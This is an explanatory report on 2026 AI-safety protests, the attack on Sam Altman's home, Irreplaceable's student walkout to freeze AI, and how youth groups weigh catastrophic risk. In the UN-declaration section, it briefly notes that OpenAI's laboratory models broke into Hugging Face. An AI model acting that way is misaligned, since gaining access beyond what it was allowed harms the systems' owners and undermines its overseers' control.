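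Many marchers had other concerns. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors who feared for their livelihoods and people worried about data centres and water. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks AI could end humanity, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and did not want to support what he saw as a general left-wing protest against big technology companies. PauseAI UK's review of the year still called the march the largest protest so far to focus only on AI's risks.

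Stop the AI Race held its first large march in San Francisco on 21 March, from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then xAI's. Trazzi aimed it mainly at Anthropic's employees, who he thought had joined expecting the company to be responsible. Most of the people Understanding AI's reporter talked to worried most about AI taking over and killing people. The march was much bigger than earlier American protests about AI safety, which had drawn about 25 people, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the crowd as mostly men, nearly all white, and small enough to fit into a couple of train carriages.

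The second San Francisco march, on 11 July, was about twice as large as the first and included students as well as people who work in AI. Marchers complained about rents, job cuts and environmental damage as well as existential risk. Trazzi led chants swearing at Altman and at Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. PauseAI's code of conduct would have forbidden those chants. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page later listed the campaign as a partner in the October student walkout.

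Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought PauseAI far more attention. Tens of thousands of people signed up to the British branch within days, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). Its first protest, in 2023, had two participants. The branch marched to Downing Street on 21 November, and Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported a crowd in the hundreds. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) gave a higher estimate, but that was still a small fraction of the number who had signed up.

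Two weeks later Pull the Plug held its own march, supported by Amnesty International and other groups. Its spokesman asked for "people-led regulation", according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), and protesters' banners called for a halt to new data centres, though neither is a demand to pause frontier AI.

| March | Estimates of the crowd | Main demand |
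| --- | --- | --- |
| London, 28 February | PauseAI UK: around 300. PauseAI: more than 300. Transformer: 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug: 500 over the whole day. Extinction Rebellion UK: thousands | Chief executives should publicly support a pause |
| San Francisco, 21 March | Trazzi: nearly 200. Understanding AI: 200. Transformer: between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | A conditional pause |
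| San Francisco, 11 July | Financial Express: about 400 | A conditional pause |
| London, 21 November | Anews and Yeni Şafak: hundreds. ETV Bharat: roughly 1,000 | A pause on frontier AI |
| London, 5 December | Anews: hundreds | Regulation that puts people first |

The claim of "thousands" in February is almost certainly wrong, because the organisers had an incentive to count generously and still reported a few hundred. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 is easier to reconcile with the other counts, since it includes people who came only to the discussion after the march.

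### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, with attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences. He also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer said that Moreno-Gama had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI and that a mental health crisis, "not any desire to harm", explained his actions.

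On 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The lawyer said her client had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Court filings say the accused man warned in his writings of humanity's "impending extinction", which led reporters to look for links with protest groups. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that none explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he had written that it was "time to actually act". Elmore said he had never held an official role, and that the forum was separate from the channels her American group uses to organise.

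Stop AI said he had also joined its public forum and, several months before the attack, asked there whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They have a strong interest in distancing themselves from him, but their accounts are specific, and 34 messages in two years suggest only a slight connection.

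### Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when nobody calls for violence. She also pointed to an earlier warning sign from November 2025, when Kirchner, then 27, allegedly hit Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, during a dispute and, by Hall's account, said he had given up on non-violence. Stop AI expelled him and he disappeared. A member of the group told the police that he might be a danger to AI company staff, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Callers told the police that he had threatened to kill people there, but Stop AI's members say they knew of no specific threat. He was still missing in April 2026.

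Some people in the movement share part of her concern. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn, who had noticed that Kirchner was depressed, thought anxiety about a coming catastrophe had led to his disappearance.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign for regulation or a pause. He thinks ignoring them is more dangerous. In his account, the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued that protests should continue in order to "give people something other than violence to do".

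Transformer made a different criticism, arguing that AI safety advocates had raised the alarm before building a broad movement in which frightened people could do something useful, and that this may have made an attack foreseeable. It also noted that AI safety insiders condemned the attack while many people outside the field cheered it online. Much of that approval seemed to express anger at billionaires rather than concern about extinction.

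Altman said fear about AI "is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He also suggested that a critical magazine profile of him might have played a part.

The evidence is too limited to settle the argument. Warnings of extinction may well have shaped what the defendant feared. But his lawyer attributes his actions to psychosis, no court has yet decided the case, and many people have heard the same warnings and done nothing violent. Even if such warnings make violence slightly more likely, they could still be true, but campaigners would have good reason to avoid giving confident dates for the end of the world or directing anger at particular people, as the chants in San Francisco did three months after the attack.

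Transformer also raised a harder problem, that someone convinced superintelligence will kill everyone may come to see violence as the lesser evil. Apart from the moral case against violence, that reasoning contradicts the campaigners' own account of the race. If no company can end the race by stopping alone, hurting one company's chief executive can't end it either. Such an attack would also make it harder to achieve the cooperation that campaigners want between companies and governments.

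## What did students demand in the October 2026 walkout to freeze AI?

Students who walked out of class on 20 October 2026 demanded a halt to new AI development until the public had more say over the technology, a share of the wealth it creates and better protection from its dangers. A new organisation, Irreplaceable, set the demand and coordinated protests in about 50 places across the United States. Local speakers mostly talked about jobs, surveillance, data centres or schooling. Reporters rarely quoted anyone on whether AI could kill large numbers of people.

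### Irreplaceable's aims and plan

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. The report, which is hostile, traces some of Irreplaceable's staff to the Sunrise Movement and the climate group 350.org. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the founders as climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions.

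Irreplaceable has three aims. It wants ordinary Americans, not companies, to decide how and where people use AI ("a say"). It wants an economy that works for everyone, not just AI companies and their executives ("a stake"). It also wants to prevent "the development of AI systems that pose existential risks to humans and the planet" ("a slowdown").

That last definition doesn't match the usual meaning of "slowdown". A slowdown would normally let all AI development continue at a lower speed, whereas this aim would stop one kind of system and leave the rest alone. Irreplaceable specifies on its careers page that this kind is superintelligence, so its long-term aim is closer to ControlAI's ban than to a freeze.

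Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a goal for each year up to 2030:

- **2026:** Recruit people who are already angry about data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children.
- **2027:** Bring workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organisations, and agree on a federal agenda.
- **2028:** Press every politician who wants the movement's support to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown.
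- **2029:** Push a new president and Congress to pass a federal law in their first hundred days, including "a hard line against catastrophic risk".
- **2030:** Have binding rules in force by 1 January, among them a legal barrier to developing AI that endangers people and the planet.

The walkout belongs to the first stage, when Irreplaceable mainly wants large numbers of supporters. The group does not expect its coalition to agree on what a law should contain until 2027, so students were demanding a freeze before anyone had negotiated its details.

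The plan is slow given the warnings that Irreplaceable uses to recruit people. Anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030 would think that rules in 2030 might come too late. A freeze would in principle solve this problem because it would start at once, but the plan doesn't include one. A freeze from the day of the walkout until the planned rules took effect would have lasted more than three years.

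### What would the freeze stop, and what would end it?

The wording of the demand changed during the campaign. Irreplaceable's job advert *Distributed Organizer* gave the students' single demand as "pause AI and bring it under public control". By the walkout, the slogan was "Freeze AI Now", and "a say" had replaced public control, which could mean anything from regulation to public ownership.

News reports all describe a freeze on AI development, but they differ on what would end it. WTXL, in Florida, listed three conditions: a public say in AI, a share of the wealth, and safeguards. FOX 5 DC reported that the freeze would last until the public had a voice in how companies develop and deploy AI, and it listed the economic stake and the safeguards as separate demands. A Boston station mentioned safety measures and public oversight, while Denver7 mentioned only regulations that give the public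 a say.

These differences could change the length of the freeze by years. Congress could create a public oversight body with a single law. Giving the public a share of AI's wealth might take new taxes or some form of public ownership, and people would argue for a long time about how large a share was enough.

It is also unclear what counts as new development. Under a freeze, a company would presumably have to stop training its next frontier model but could probably keep selling its existing ones. The demand leaves open whether the company could retrain an existing model to fix a security flaw, whether a hospital could adapt one to read scans, or whether a university could train a small one for research. SB 53 and PauseAI's treaty proposal both address this with a computing-power threshold. The reported versions of the freeze include no threshold or exemptions, and they don't specify who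 would enforce the halt or decide when the public had gained enough say.

The organisers in Boston wanted a national freeze, which would stop American companies regardless of what Chinese companies did. Two of Irreplaceable's partners have demands that deal with other developers more directly. Stop the AI Race wants its conditional pause. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election, wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

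All three could march together because each could see the walkout as a step towards its own goal. But they would disagree if Congress ever took up the idea, since someone who favours a conditional pause might fear that a freeze in one country would give another the lead. Neither the slogan nor the reported demands resolve this disagreement, though slogans have to be short, and students could reasonably say that legislators should work out the details.

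### How Irreplaceable organised the walkout

Irreplaceable hired people to find and coach the students who would lead the walkout. The application form, *Distributed Organizer Contractor*, offered $2,000 a week for full-time work on six-to-eight-week contracts starting on 1 September. That was a week before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning can't have prompted the walkout, although the attention surely helped it.

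Each organiser was to look after about a dozen "flagship" campuses. They would start with their own contacts, research and campus organisations, then hold many introductory calls to persuade students to lead a walkout. They would then meet the leaders regularly to set goals and choose tactics, and help when university administrators objected, teammates proved unreliable or too few people signed up. They would also coach students at other campuses who volunteered on their own. A political partnerships team and a programme for online creators would work alongside the organisers.

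The form asked applicants whether they knew students who might lead a walkout, and at which schools. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative starts campus clubs in much the same way, but Irreplaceable needed leaders for a one-day protest and had seven weeks to find them. Paying organisers is common in politics, but a critic quoted by Protos called the campaign astroturfing. Protos also reports that Jeremy Ornstein, an Irreplaceable strategist, works for the Center for AI Safety.

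Irreplaceable first listed 18 partner organisations and later 22. They include Gen-Z for Change, the Sunrise Movement, Stop the AI Race and Voters of Tomorrow, which organises young voters. Many of the others, such as National Nurses United, Women's March, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch, are neither youth groups nor mainly concerned with AI. Encode and PauseAI were not on the list. Local groups that were not national partners also took part, including the Massachusetts AI Action Network, which sponsored the Boston event.

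Irreplaceable's campaign page presented near-term harms alongside extinction, and fear of extinction was a large part of its case for a freeze. Irreplaceable promised that people would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. Above that promise, it quoted five current or former AI company employees. One of them, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had written that AI "might kill everyone" and that "we need to slow down". Irreplaceable also compared the walkout with the nuclear freeze protest of 1982.

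### How many campuses and how many people?

Irreplaceable wanted students at more than 100 campuses to walk out, but protests took place at about half as many sites. FOX 5 DC reported beforehand that students from more than 50 campuses planned to take part. On the day, WTXL expected protests at more than 50 "locations", and KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and campuses. The outlets counted different things, and KQED's figure includes city rallies, such as the one in San Francisco, so the number of campuses was probably below 50.

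At one point during planning, Irreplaceable listed 19 campus walkouts and three community walkouts in 12 states and Washington, D.C., all marked "Details coming soon." TGCOM24's count of protests in 31 states suggests that the campaign had spread much further by the end, with an average of fewer than two sites per state.

There seems to be no published national count of participants. TGCOM24 referred to "thousands" of students without giving a source. Even 2,000 people across 50 sites would average 40 per site. KQED counted about two dozen outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported "dozens" of students at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. The total could have reached the low thousands if some other campuses drew larger crowds, but these two local estimates do little to support that.

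The crowds were also smaller than Irreplaceable had hoped. On its application form, it had asked candidates how they would help a student build a walkout "from a few people to a few hundred". In San Francisco, Stop the AI Race had drawn about 400 people in July, though that march was on a Saturday and the walkout was on a Tuesday. Protests at dozens of sites on one day were still a considerable achievement for an organisation less than two months old, and none of the earlier marches to pause AI had spread so widely.

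### Boston and Howard

Boston had the most ambitious local plan. Boston 25 News (2026) reported that organisers expected students from seven universities and colleges, including MIT and Harvard, to gather outside the Massachusetts State House for two hours. The organisers planned speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety.

Some students at Northeastern and other Boston colleges walked out. Nian Farrell-Roman, a Northeastern student, told Boston 25 News that AI should be "more regulated on both sides". David Green, one of the organisers, said that people were increasingly worried about AI's effect on their lives "and the risk that it poses", but he didn't specify the risk in the remarks the station used. Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, had different priorities: "educators, not ed-tech" and "schools, not screens". A school district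 could meet much of the teachers' demand by buying less software, without a freeze on AI development.

Students at Howard University in Washington planned to leave class at 12:30 p.m. FOX 5 DC published a short report before the protest, based on information from Irreplaceable. Its headline mistakenly referred to a data centre freeze, but the report mentioned safeguards against "catastrophic risks", a phrase that none of the other campus reports used. The phrase came from the national organisers, since the station quoted no Howard students.

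The headline is understandable, because many protesters elsewhere did want to stop data centres. But a mayor who read it might think that opposing a new data centre would satisfy the students.

### Florida and Colorado

At Florida A&M, a historically Black university in Tallahassee, students organised with Dream Defenders and focused on AI-powered surveillance of people and their communities. One participant, Adriana Clanton, also raised hiring, citing a lawsuit over job applicants who were rejected by an AI system rather than a recruiter. She said young people should speak up so that they could have job opportunities.

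Both complaints resemble Encode's first campaign, which opposed algorithms in the bail system. They concern tools that police and employers already use, so freezing new development would leave those tools in place. Giving the public "a say" fits the students' concerns better than a freeze does, because it would let people restrict how organisations use existing AI.

Genevieve Morrison, a final-year environmental engineering student, organised the walkout at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university in Golden. She was most concerned about AI's long-term effect on the climate. She also described classmates who use AI "with impunity" for tests and homework, and computing students who have spent four years learning to code and now face employers that may not need them. Students made posters, gave speeches and led chants before leaving for the next protest, in downtown Denver.

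That rally took place outside Colorado's Public Utilities Commission, a sensible place to protest against data centres because it regulates electricity companies. The organiser, John Henry Williams, wanted the governor, the mayor and the city council to act immediately, and he urged the crowd to keep data centres out of Colorado communities. State and local officials have real power over where companies build but much less over what a company in San Francisco trains, so asking them for a freeze made it look more like a demand about land and electricity.

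### Where catastrophic risk appeared

| Site | The national demand, as reported | What local speakers or signs stressed | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Boston** | A freeze until there are stronger safety measures and public oversight | Regulation, jobs, privacy, schools | Only hinted at, as "safety" and "risk" |
| **Howard** | A freeze until the public has a voice, with a stake and safeguards | No students quoted; the headline was about data centres | Named, in the national organisers' demand |
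| **Florida A&M** | A pause until the public has more say, a share and stronger protections | Surveillance and automated hiring | Only hinted at, as "safety protections" |
| **Colorado School of Mines** | A freeze until regulations give the public a say | Climate, coding jobs, cheating | Absent from the report |
| **Downtown Denver** | As at the School of Mines | Data centres and a statewide moratorium | Absent from the report |
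| **SUNY Purchase and Fordham** | New restrictions and guardrails | Entry-level jobs, loss of reading and writing skills | Only hinted at; a Fordham student called AI "dangerous" |
| **San Francisco** | A pause so that the public and Congress can set rules | Unelected technology companies; water | Represented by a speaker from Stop the AI Race |

The table covers what reporters chose to broadcast. Local news reports are short and usually quote one to three people, so other speakers may well have talked about extinction. TGCOM24 described signs reading "Pause frontier training now", a much more technical slogan than "Freeze AI Now" and close to what the pause movements want. One of the speakers in San Francisco was Max Blair, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, although the signs KQED described were about "Big Tech" and water for data centres.

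Even so, the pattern is fairly consistent. Irreplaceable featured catastrophic risk prominently on its page and included it in the demand it gave to FOX 5 DC, but reports on local protests used a general word like "safety" or didn't mention the risk at all. The group's plan makes this likely, because it tells organisers to start with whatever already makes people angry. A student worried about finding a first job can also explain that worry better than anyone else, while few students can add much to the argument about superintelligence.

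Ryan Dolinsky, a final-year student of mathematics, computer science and social sciences at SUNY Purchase, told News 12 about the entry-level coding jobs that AI might replace. A freeze would help protect those jobs only if the main threat to them came from future models rather than present ones. Zoe Marks, another final-year student there, complained that people already need AI to write basic essays. That problem would continue under a freeze unless schools or companies also restricted existing models.

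The students could still have had good reasons to support the demand. They may have thought that stopping new models would allow time to deal with the existing ones, or that a large demand would win smaller concessions. But a politician who listened only to the speeches would have heard requests about surveillance, hiring, schools and electricity, most of which could be met without slowing frontier AI.

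### Replies, and what came next

AI companies and members of Congress do not seem to have replied directly to the walkout. The supportive statements on Irreplaceable's page all date from before the walkout. Dario Amodei wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models, and two days later Sam Altman named losing control of the future to AI as an outcome to avoid. Irreplaceable used both statements as evidence for its case, but neither executive had endorsed a freeze lasting until the public got a say and a stake.

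Two bills on superintelligence also came before the walkout, so neither can be a result of it. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, the closest thing in Congress to what the students wanted. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* compares it with a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Britain later that month, which defines superintelligence as a system that could "disempower state authorities".

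TGCOM24 suggested that student pressure was beginning to influence politics, citing bills in most states to regulate AI in education and require AI literacy. This is weak evidence of success. The report gave no example of a legislator who acted because of the protests, and legislators who require AI literacy are assuming that students will keep using AI.

On the day of the walkout, a few dozen students at San Diego State marched in a separate protest to demand that the California State University system cancel its contract with OpenAI, according to KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026). The system paid $17 million in 2025, without competitive bidding, to give students and staff an educational version of ChatGPT, and later renewed the contract for three years at $39 million. Campuses had cut jobs during a budget crisis in the school year before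 the first contract. The marchers also objected to the use of AI by immigration authorities and the Israeli military.

Claudia Gonzalez, an intern with the group Students for Quality Education, told KPBS that many students no longer know how to write sentences or basic emails. Amy Bentley-Smith, a spokeswoman for the university system, replied that the system respected students' right to speak, but that higher education could not ignore AI and had to prepare graduates for an economy that increasingly requires AI skills. A 2025 survey by the system gives the students some support. Most respondents doubted that AI was benefiting education overall, and the vast majority of students who used ChatGPT used the free version rather than the one the university was paying for.

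These students had asked for something their university could do, so officials had to defend their own decision. A university president had no power to meet the national demand to freeze AI and could only agree or disagree with it.

The organisers in Boston said they wanted more than a one-day protest, and Green described the next task as a grassroots effort to engage politicians and write policy. Irreplaceable had timed the walkout for two weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November and told potential organisers that students would then "go vote". Coaches' contracts that began on 1 September and lasted eight weeks would have ended on 27 October, a week before the vote. Unless Irreplaceable extended those contracts, the student leaders had to keep their groups going without the coaches who had recruited them. Irreplaceable's next planned stage is the 2027 coalition, which will have to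 decide what a freeze or a slowdown would mean in law.

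## How do youth groups focused on near-term harms treat catastrophic risk?

Most of these groups don't mention catastrophic risk. Students who protest against AI over jobs, war, surveillance or schooling rarely deny that it could kill large numbers of people, but their arguments don't depend on that possibility. A few youth organisations have signed a platform that includes catastrophic risk. One campus group, at Stanford, argues that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

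### Protests against OpenAI

Common Dreams reported that the August 2026 sit-in at OpenAI's Washington lobbying office followed a training session on organising campuses against "tech companies propping up authoritarianism". The Sunrise Movement, the boycott campaign QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America (YDSA) ran the session. More than 30 students gathered at the office and unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future". *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the 13 people removed as students.

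The organisers wanted elected officials to "Dump Big Tech". Sunrise's executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, said technology billionaires were building unpopular data centres, taking people's jobs, polluting the planet and spending millions to prevent regulation. Common Dreams added that OpenAI had sought legal immunity if AI causes mass killing, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Neither Shiney-Ajay nor the student organiser quoted in the article mentioned this, although it would have tied their complaint about lobbying directly to catastrophic risk.

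Sunrise is used to campaigning against a looming catastrophe, but *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves* (Weigel, 2026) reports that it now barely talks about the climate programme that made its name and concentrates on opposing authoritarianism. The head of another environmental group told Weigel that goals set for 2050 had not motivated people much. If Sunrise has drawn the same lesson, it has little reason to lead with extinction, which sounds even more remote to most voters than climate change. It isn't hostile to the idea, though, since two months after the sit-in it was a partner in the walkout, whose organisers want to prevent AI that poses existential risks.

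The QuitGPT boycott began after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave millions of dollars to a super PAC supporting President Trump. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower support group Psst.org, QuitGPT's organisers said they would end the boycott if OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and if the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. "We are not an anti-AI movement," they said. They keep the request narrow because they think people are more likely to join a boycott when it is easy.

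Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* presents QuitGPT as a youth campaign concerned with who controls AI. The campaign has student organisers at Harvard, Stanford and several other universities, and a group of high school students in Minnesota is trying to start clubs. Technology workers and older public figures also support it. Futurism's *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* reports that about 50 people attended the campaign's rally at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in March 2026, where they complained about jobs, water, electricity bills and surveillance.

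Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) explains that the campaign tells people to move to other chatbots. Switching makes sense if the problem is OpenAI's politics, but it does nothing about the danger that worries PauseAI, because a customer who leaves ChatGPT for Claude gives the money to another company building frontier models. Stop the AI Race protested outside Anthropic, which makes Claude, in the same month as QuitGPT's rally. QuitGPT doesn't mention loss of control, but many people worried about catastrophe share its demand on autonomous weapons.

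YDSA is also silent on catastrophic AI risk. Jacobin's *America's Next Generation of Socialist Organizers* (2026) describes a conference of more than 400 YDSA members that focused on student workers, immigration enforcement and mass action planned for May Day 2028. AI was not among the main priorities.

### War, surveillance and the classroom

Students walked out of Stanford's graduation ceremony during a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Stanford Students for Justice in Palestine organised the protest and said "hundreds" took part, which Global News could not confirm. The group condemned Google's part in the rapid expansion of AI and its work with Israel and US immigration authorities. One sign read "ICE spies with Google AI". The protesters were condemning Google more than asking for a particular policy.

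Students for a Democratic Society at San José State made the more specific demand that the university cut ties with "war profiteers". On 22 April 2026 the group led more than a dozen students in a noisy protest against the university's new AI Center for Civic and Social Good, backed by Nvidia, Alphabet and OpenAI. Some hung a banner over the sign, renaming it the "AI Center for War and Genocide". Fight Back! News' *San Jose students disrupt so-called "AI Center for Civic and Social Good"*, a sympathetic account, traces the protest to a two-year campaign that had earlier targeted the arms company Lockheed Martin. These students see AI companies as new suppliers to a war they already opposed.

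The San Diego State students who marched in October wanted their university system to cancel its OpenAI contract. They complained about learning and military use, and KPBS also reported signs about data centres and about an OpenAI co-founder's support for Trump.

A dispute over AI began at the Educational Center for the Arts in New Haven, Connecticut, when the school used it to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel, who objected that he didn't want to be "in AI". He and a fellow student, Ash Emka, organised a walkout that nearly 200 students joined, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI*. They thought AI had no place in an arts school, and Emka wanted the school to ask its own art students to make its posters. She also feared that companies would train models on her poems and that data centres would ruin the environment. On the day of the walkout, the school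 held an assembly with an administrator whose job includes developing the use of AI in local schools. The students had not been told this, and Emka said they had been "infantilized".

None of the students in these four reports mentioned superintelligence or extinction, but this is weak evidence of what they believe. A student who thinks AI might kill everyone may still see no reason to bring it up in an argument about a poster.

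The anti-war groups talk about mass death more than anyone, so "silent" is a slightly odd word for them too. Their concern is with deaths that governments cause on purpose with the help of AI. Campaigners on catastrophic risk usually mean a terrorist with a virus or an AI system that nobody controls, and the definition in California's SB 53 is similar. If an army used AI to choose targets and people approved each strike, the deaths would not fit any of the law's three kinds of catastrophe, however many there were. Students who consider Gaza the catastrophe may find it strange to hear that AI's catastrophic risks lie in the future.

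### Groups with published positions

Design It For Us, a youth coalition that started with online safety, launched an AI policy platform ahead of the 2024 election. It wanted lawmakers and companies to take responsibility for deepfakes so that young people would not have to detect every fake. The Up and Up's *Youth-led coalition of digital natives launches 'AI Policy Platform' ahead of 2024* reports that the coalition called its platform "complementary" to *AI 2030*, Encode's broader agenda, which Design It For Us and Voters of Tomorrow had both signed.

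Both groups therefore qualify, but only barely, as willing to take up the issue of catastrophic risk. *AI 2030* was mostly about near-term harms, so signing it was a small step for a group. Voters of Tomorrow has since gone further by becoming a partner in the October walkout.

Gen-Z for Change was also a partner in the walkout. This shows that it will work with people who fear extinction, but not that it agrees with everything on the organiser's website. Without a stated position of its own, the group is better left unclassified.

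The Young People's Alliance campaigns on chatbots that imitate human relationships. Its executive director, Sam Hiner, called AI companions a "crutch" that weakens children's ability to connect with other people. The alliance and several family and consumer groups want to restrict such chatbots to adults, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). The campaign does not address catastrophic risk, but it overlaps with Encode's work because Encode brings bereaved parents into its coalition.

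Adults who consult young people about AI can also influence how much they discuss catastrophic risk by choosing the topics. Canada's Gen(Z)AI assembly brought together 100 people aged 17 to 23. Its four regional forums covered chatbots, the integrity of information, age checks and data privacy (Lam, Hayes and colleagues, *Gen(Z)AI*, 2026). A participant mainly worried about superintelligence would have had to raise it under one of those topics.

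Only Stanford's Critical AI group is openly hostile to the emphasis on catastrophe. It also rejects a moratorium, so it disagrees with much of the student left as well as with PauseAI.

### The declaration read out at the United Nations

The youth summit at the United Nations on 12 August 2026 produced the broadest statement of what young people want from AI. The International Organization of Youth convened the summit with support from the Bahamas and Dominica, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Youth and AI Summit, in commemoration of International Youth Day 2026* (2026). Near the end of the day, a moderator read out a draft declaration of 11 articles and asked for a show of hands on each. He said the draft drew on the day's discussion and three weeks of consultations.

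The articles cover:

1. seats with full voting rights for young people on bodies that make AI policy
2. equal access to AI, with investment in electricity, connectivity and devices
3. AI literacy for all ages
4. privacy
5. transparency and accountability
6. regular audits for bias
7. human oversight of critical systems
8. support for workers
9. disclosure of energy and water use
10. languages and cultures that AI serves poorly
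11. protection for children

Article 7 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It would put AI that helps run water, energy or health systems under a qualified person with the power to "inspect, override, and disengage the system at any time". That could prevent a disaster, but only if the override works, which people who fear loss of control doubt. The article also would not cover models still inside a company's laboratory, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face.

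The draft contains nothing on superintelligence, engineered viruses or limits on frontier models. A focus on technology already in use can't explain the omission, since Article 4 asks governments to prepare for quantum computers that could expose today's encrypted data. The Bahamian ambassador, Stan Smith, had urged delegates that morning to set standards for the "many Frankensteins" that companies would create, but the draft does not address the possibility of a technology its makers can't stop.

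Many speakers had the opposite worry, that their countries would get too little AI. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, a representative of Tonga spoke about high connectivity costs, and a newly qualified British doctor wanted AI to help reduce delays in cancer screening. For these delegates, a long halt to AI development could itself be a near-term harm.

The declaration has no legal force. JURIST's *UN youth advocates convene to discuss AI policies* reported that it "will direct" the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology. The moderator said only that the organisers would make every effort to take the declaration to the General Assembly.

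### How the positions compare

| Group | Catastrophic risk | Main danger | Culprit | Demand | Target | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Sunrise**, at the sit-in | Silent | Corporate power, lost jobs, pollution | Technology billionaires | "Dump Big Tech" | Elected officials | Occupying a lobby |
| **QuitGPT** | Silent, except on autonomous weapons | AI that serves authoritarian government | OpenAI's leaders | No political donations, mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | OpenAI | Boycott |
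| **Stanford Students for Justice in Palestine** | Silent | Military and immigration uses | Google | None specified | Google | Graduation walkout |
| **SDS, San José State** | Silent | War and surveillance | AI and arms companies | Cut ties with them | The university | Noise protest |
| **San Diego State marchers** | Silent | Job cuts, military use, weaker learning | OpenAI and university leaders | Cancel the contract | The university system | March |
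| **New Haven art students** | Silent | Loss of human art, environmental damage | AI companies and the school | Keep AI out of an arts school | The school | Walkout |
| **Design It For Us** | Willing | Deepfakes | Companies without safeguards | Put the duty on companies and lawmakers | Lawmakers and companies | Policy platform |
| **Young People's Alliance** | Silent | Chatbots that replace friendship | Chatbot companies | Human-like chatbots for adults only | Lawmakers and companies | Coalition |
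| **UN youth declaration** | Silent, except on critical systems | Inequality and exclusion | Unaccountable developers and governments that leave young people out | Eleven principles | Governments and companies | Declaration |
| **Critical AI, Stanford** | Hostile | Concentrated corporate power | AI companies and the money behind them | Regulate AI as a normal technology | Stanford and policymakers | Research and workshops |
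| **Encode** | Central, alongside existing harms | Misuse, loss of control, harm to children | Companies without binding rules | Stronger safety laws | Legislatures | Lobbying |
| **PauseAI** | Central | Loss of control | The race to build more powerful AI | A global pause | Governments and companies | Marches and lobbying |
| **Irreplaceable** | One of three aims | AI that serves only its owners, or escapes control | AI companies and their executives | A freeze | Politicians | Class walkout |

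The groups differ most over what they blame. Most near-term campaigns blame greedy or complicit people, so they think better owners, different customers or a cancelled contract would help. PauseAI blames a race that traps even well-meaning companies. In its view, an AI company that paid its taxes, refused military work and ran on solar power could still build something that killed everyone. A Sunrise member might reply that such a company would be far more likely to stop when people asked it to.

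### Does talk of extinction distract people from other harms?

The Stanford group sets out its objection in Critical AI's 2026 manifesto, *Stanford, are you awake?*, which is described as collectively drafted and names no individual authors. Only about a dozen of the roughly 85 signatories identify themselves as current Stanford students. The others include postdoctoral researchers, professors such as the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and many people from other universities and countries, so it would be misleading to quote the manifesto simply as the view of Stanford's students.

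The argument depends on attention and money being limited. AI companies and effective altruist groups fund much of the discussion of AI, according to Critical AI, so policymakers hear too much about superintelligence and too little about surveillance, military use, environmental damage, hidden labour and harm to children. The companies benefit because nobody has to take responsibility now for a disaster that hasn't happened. Talk of extinction may also help them sell AI by making it seem powerful.

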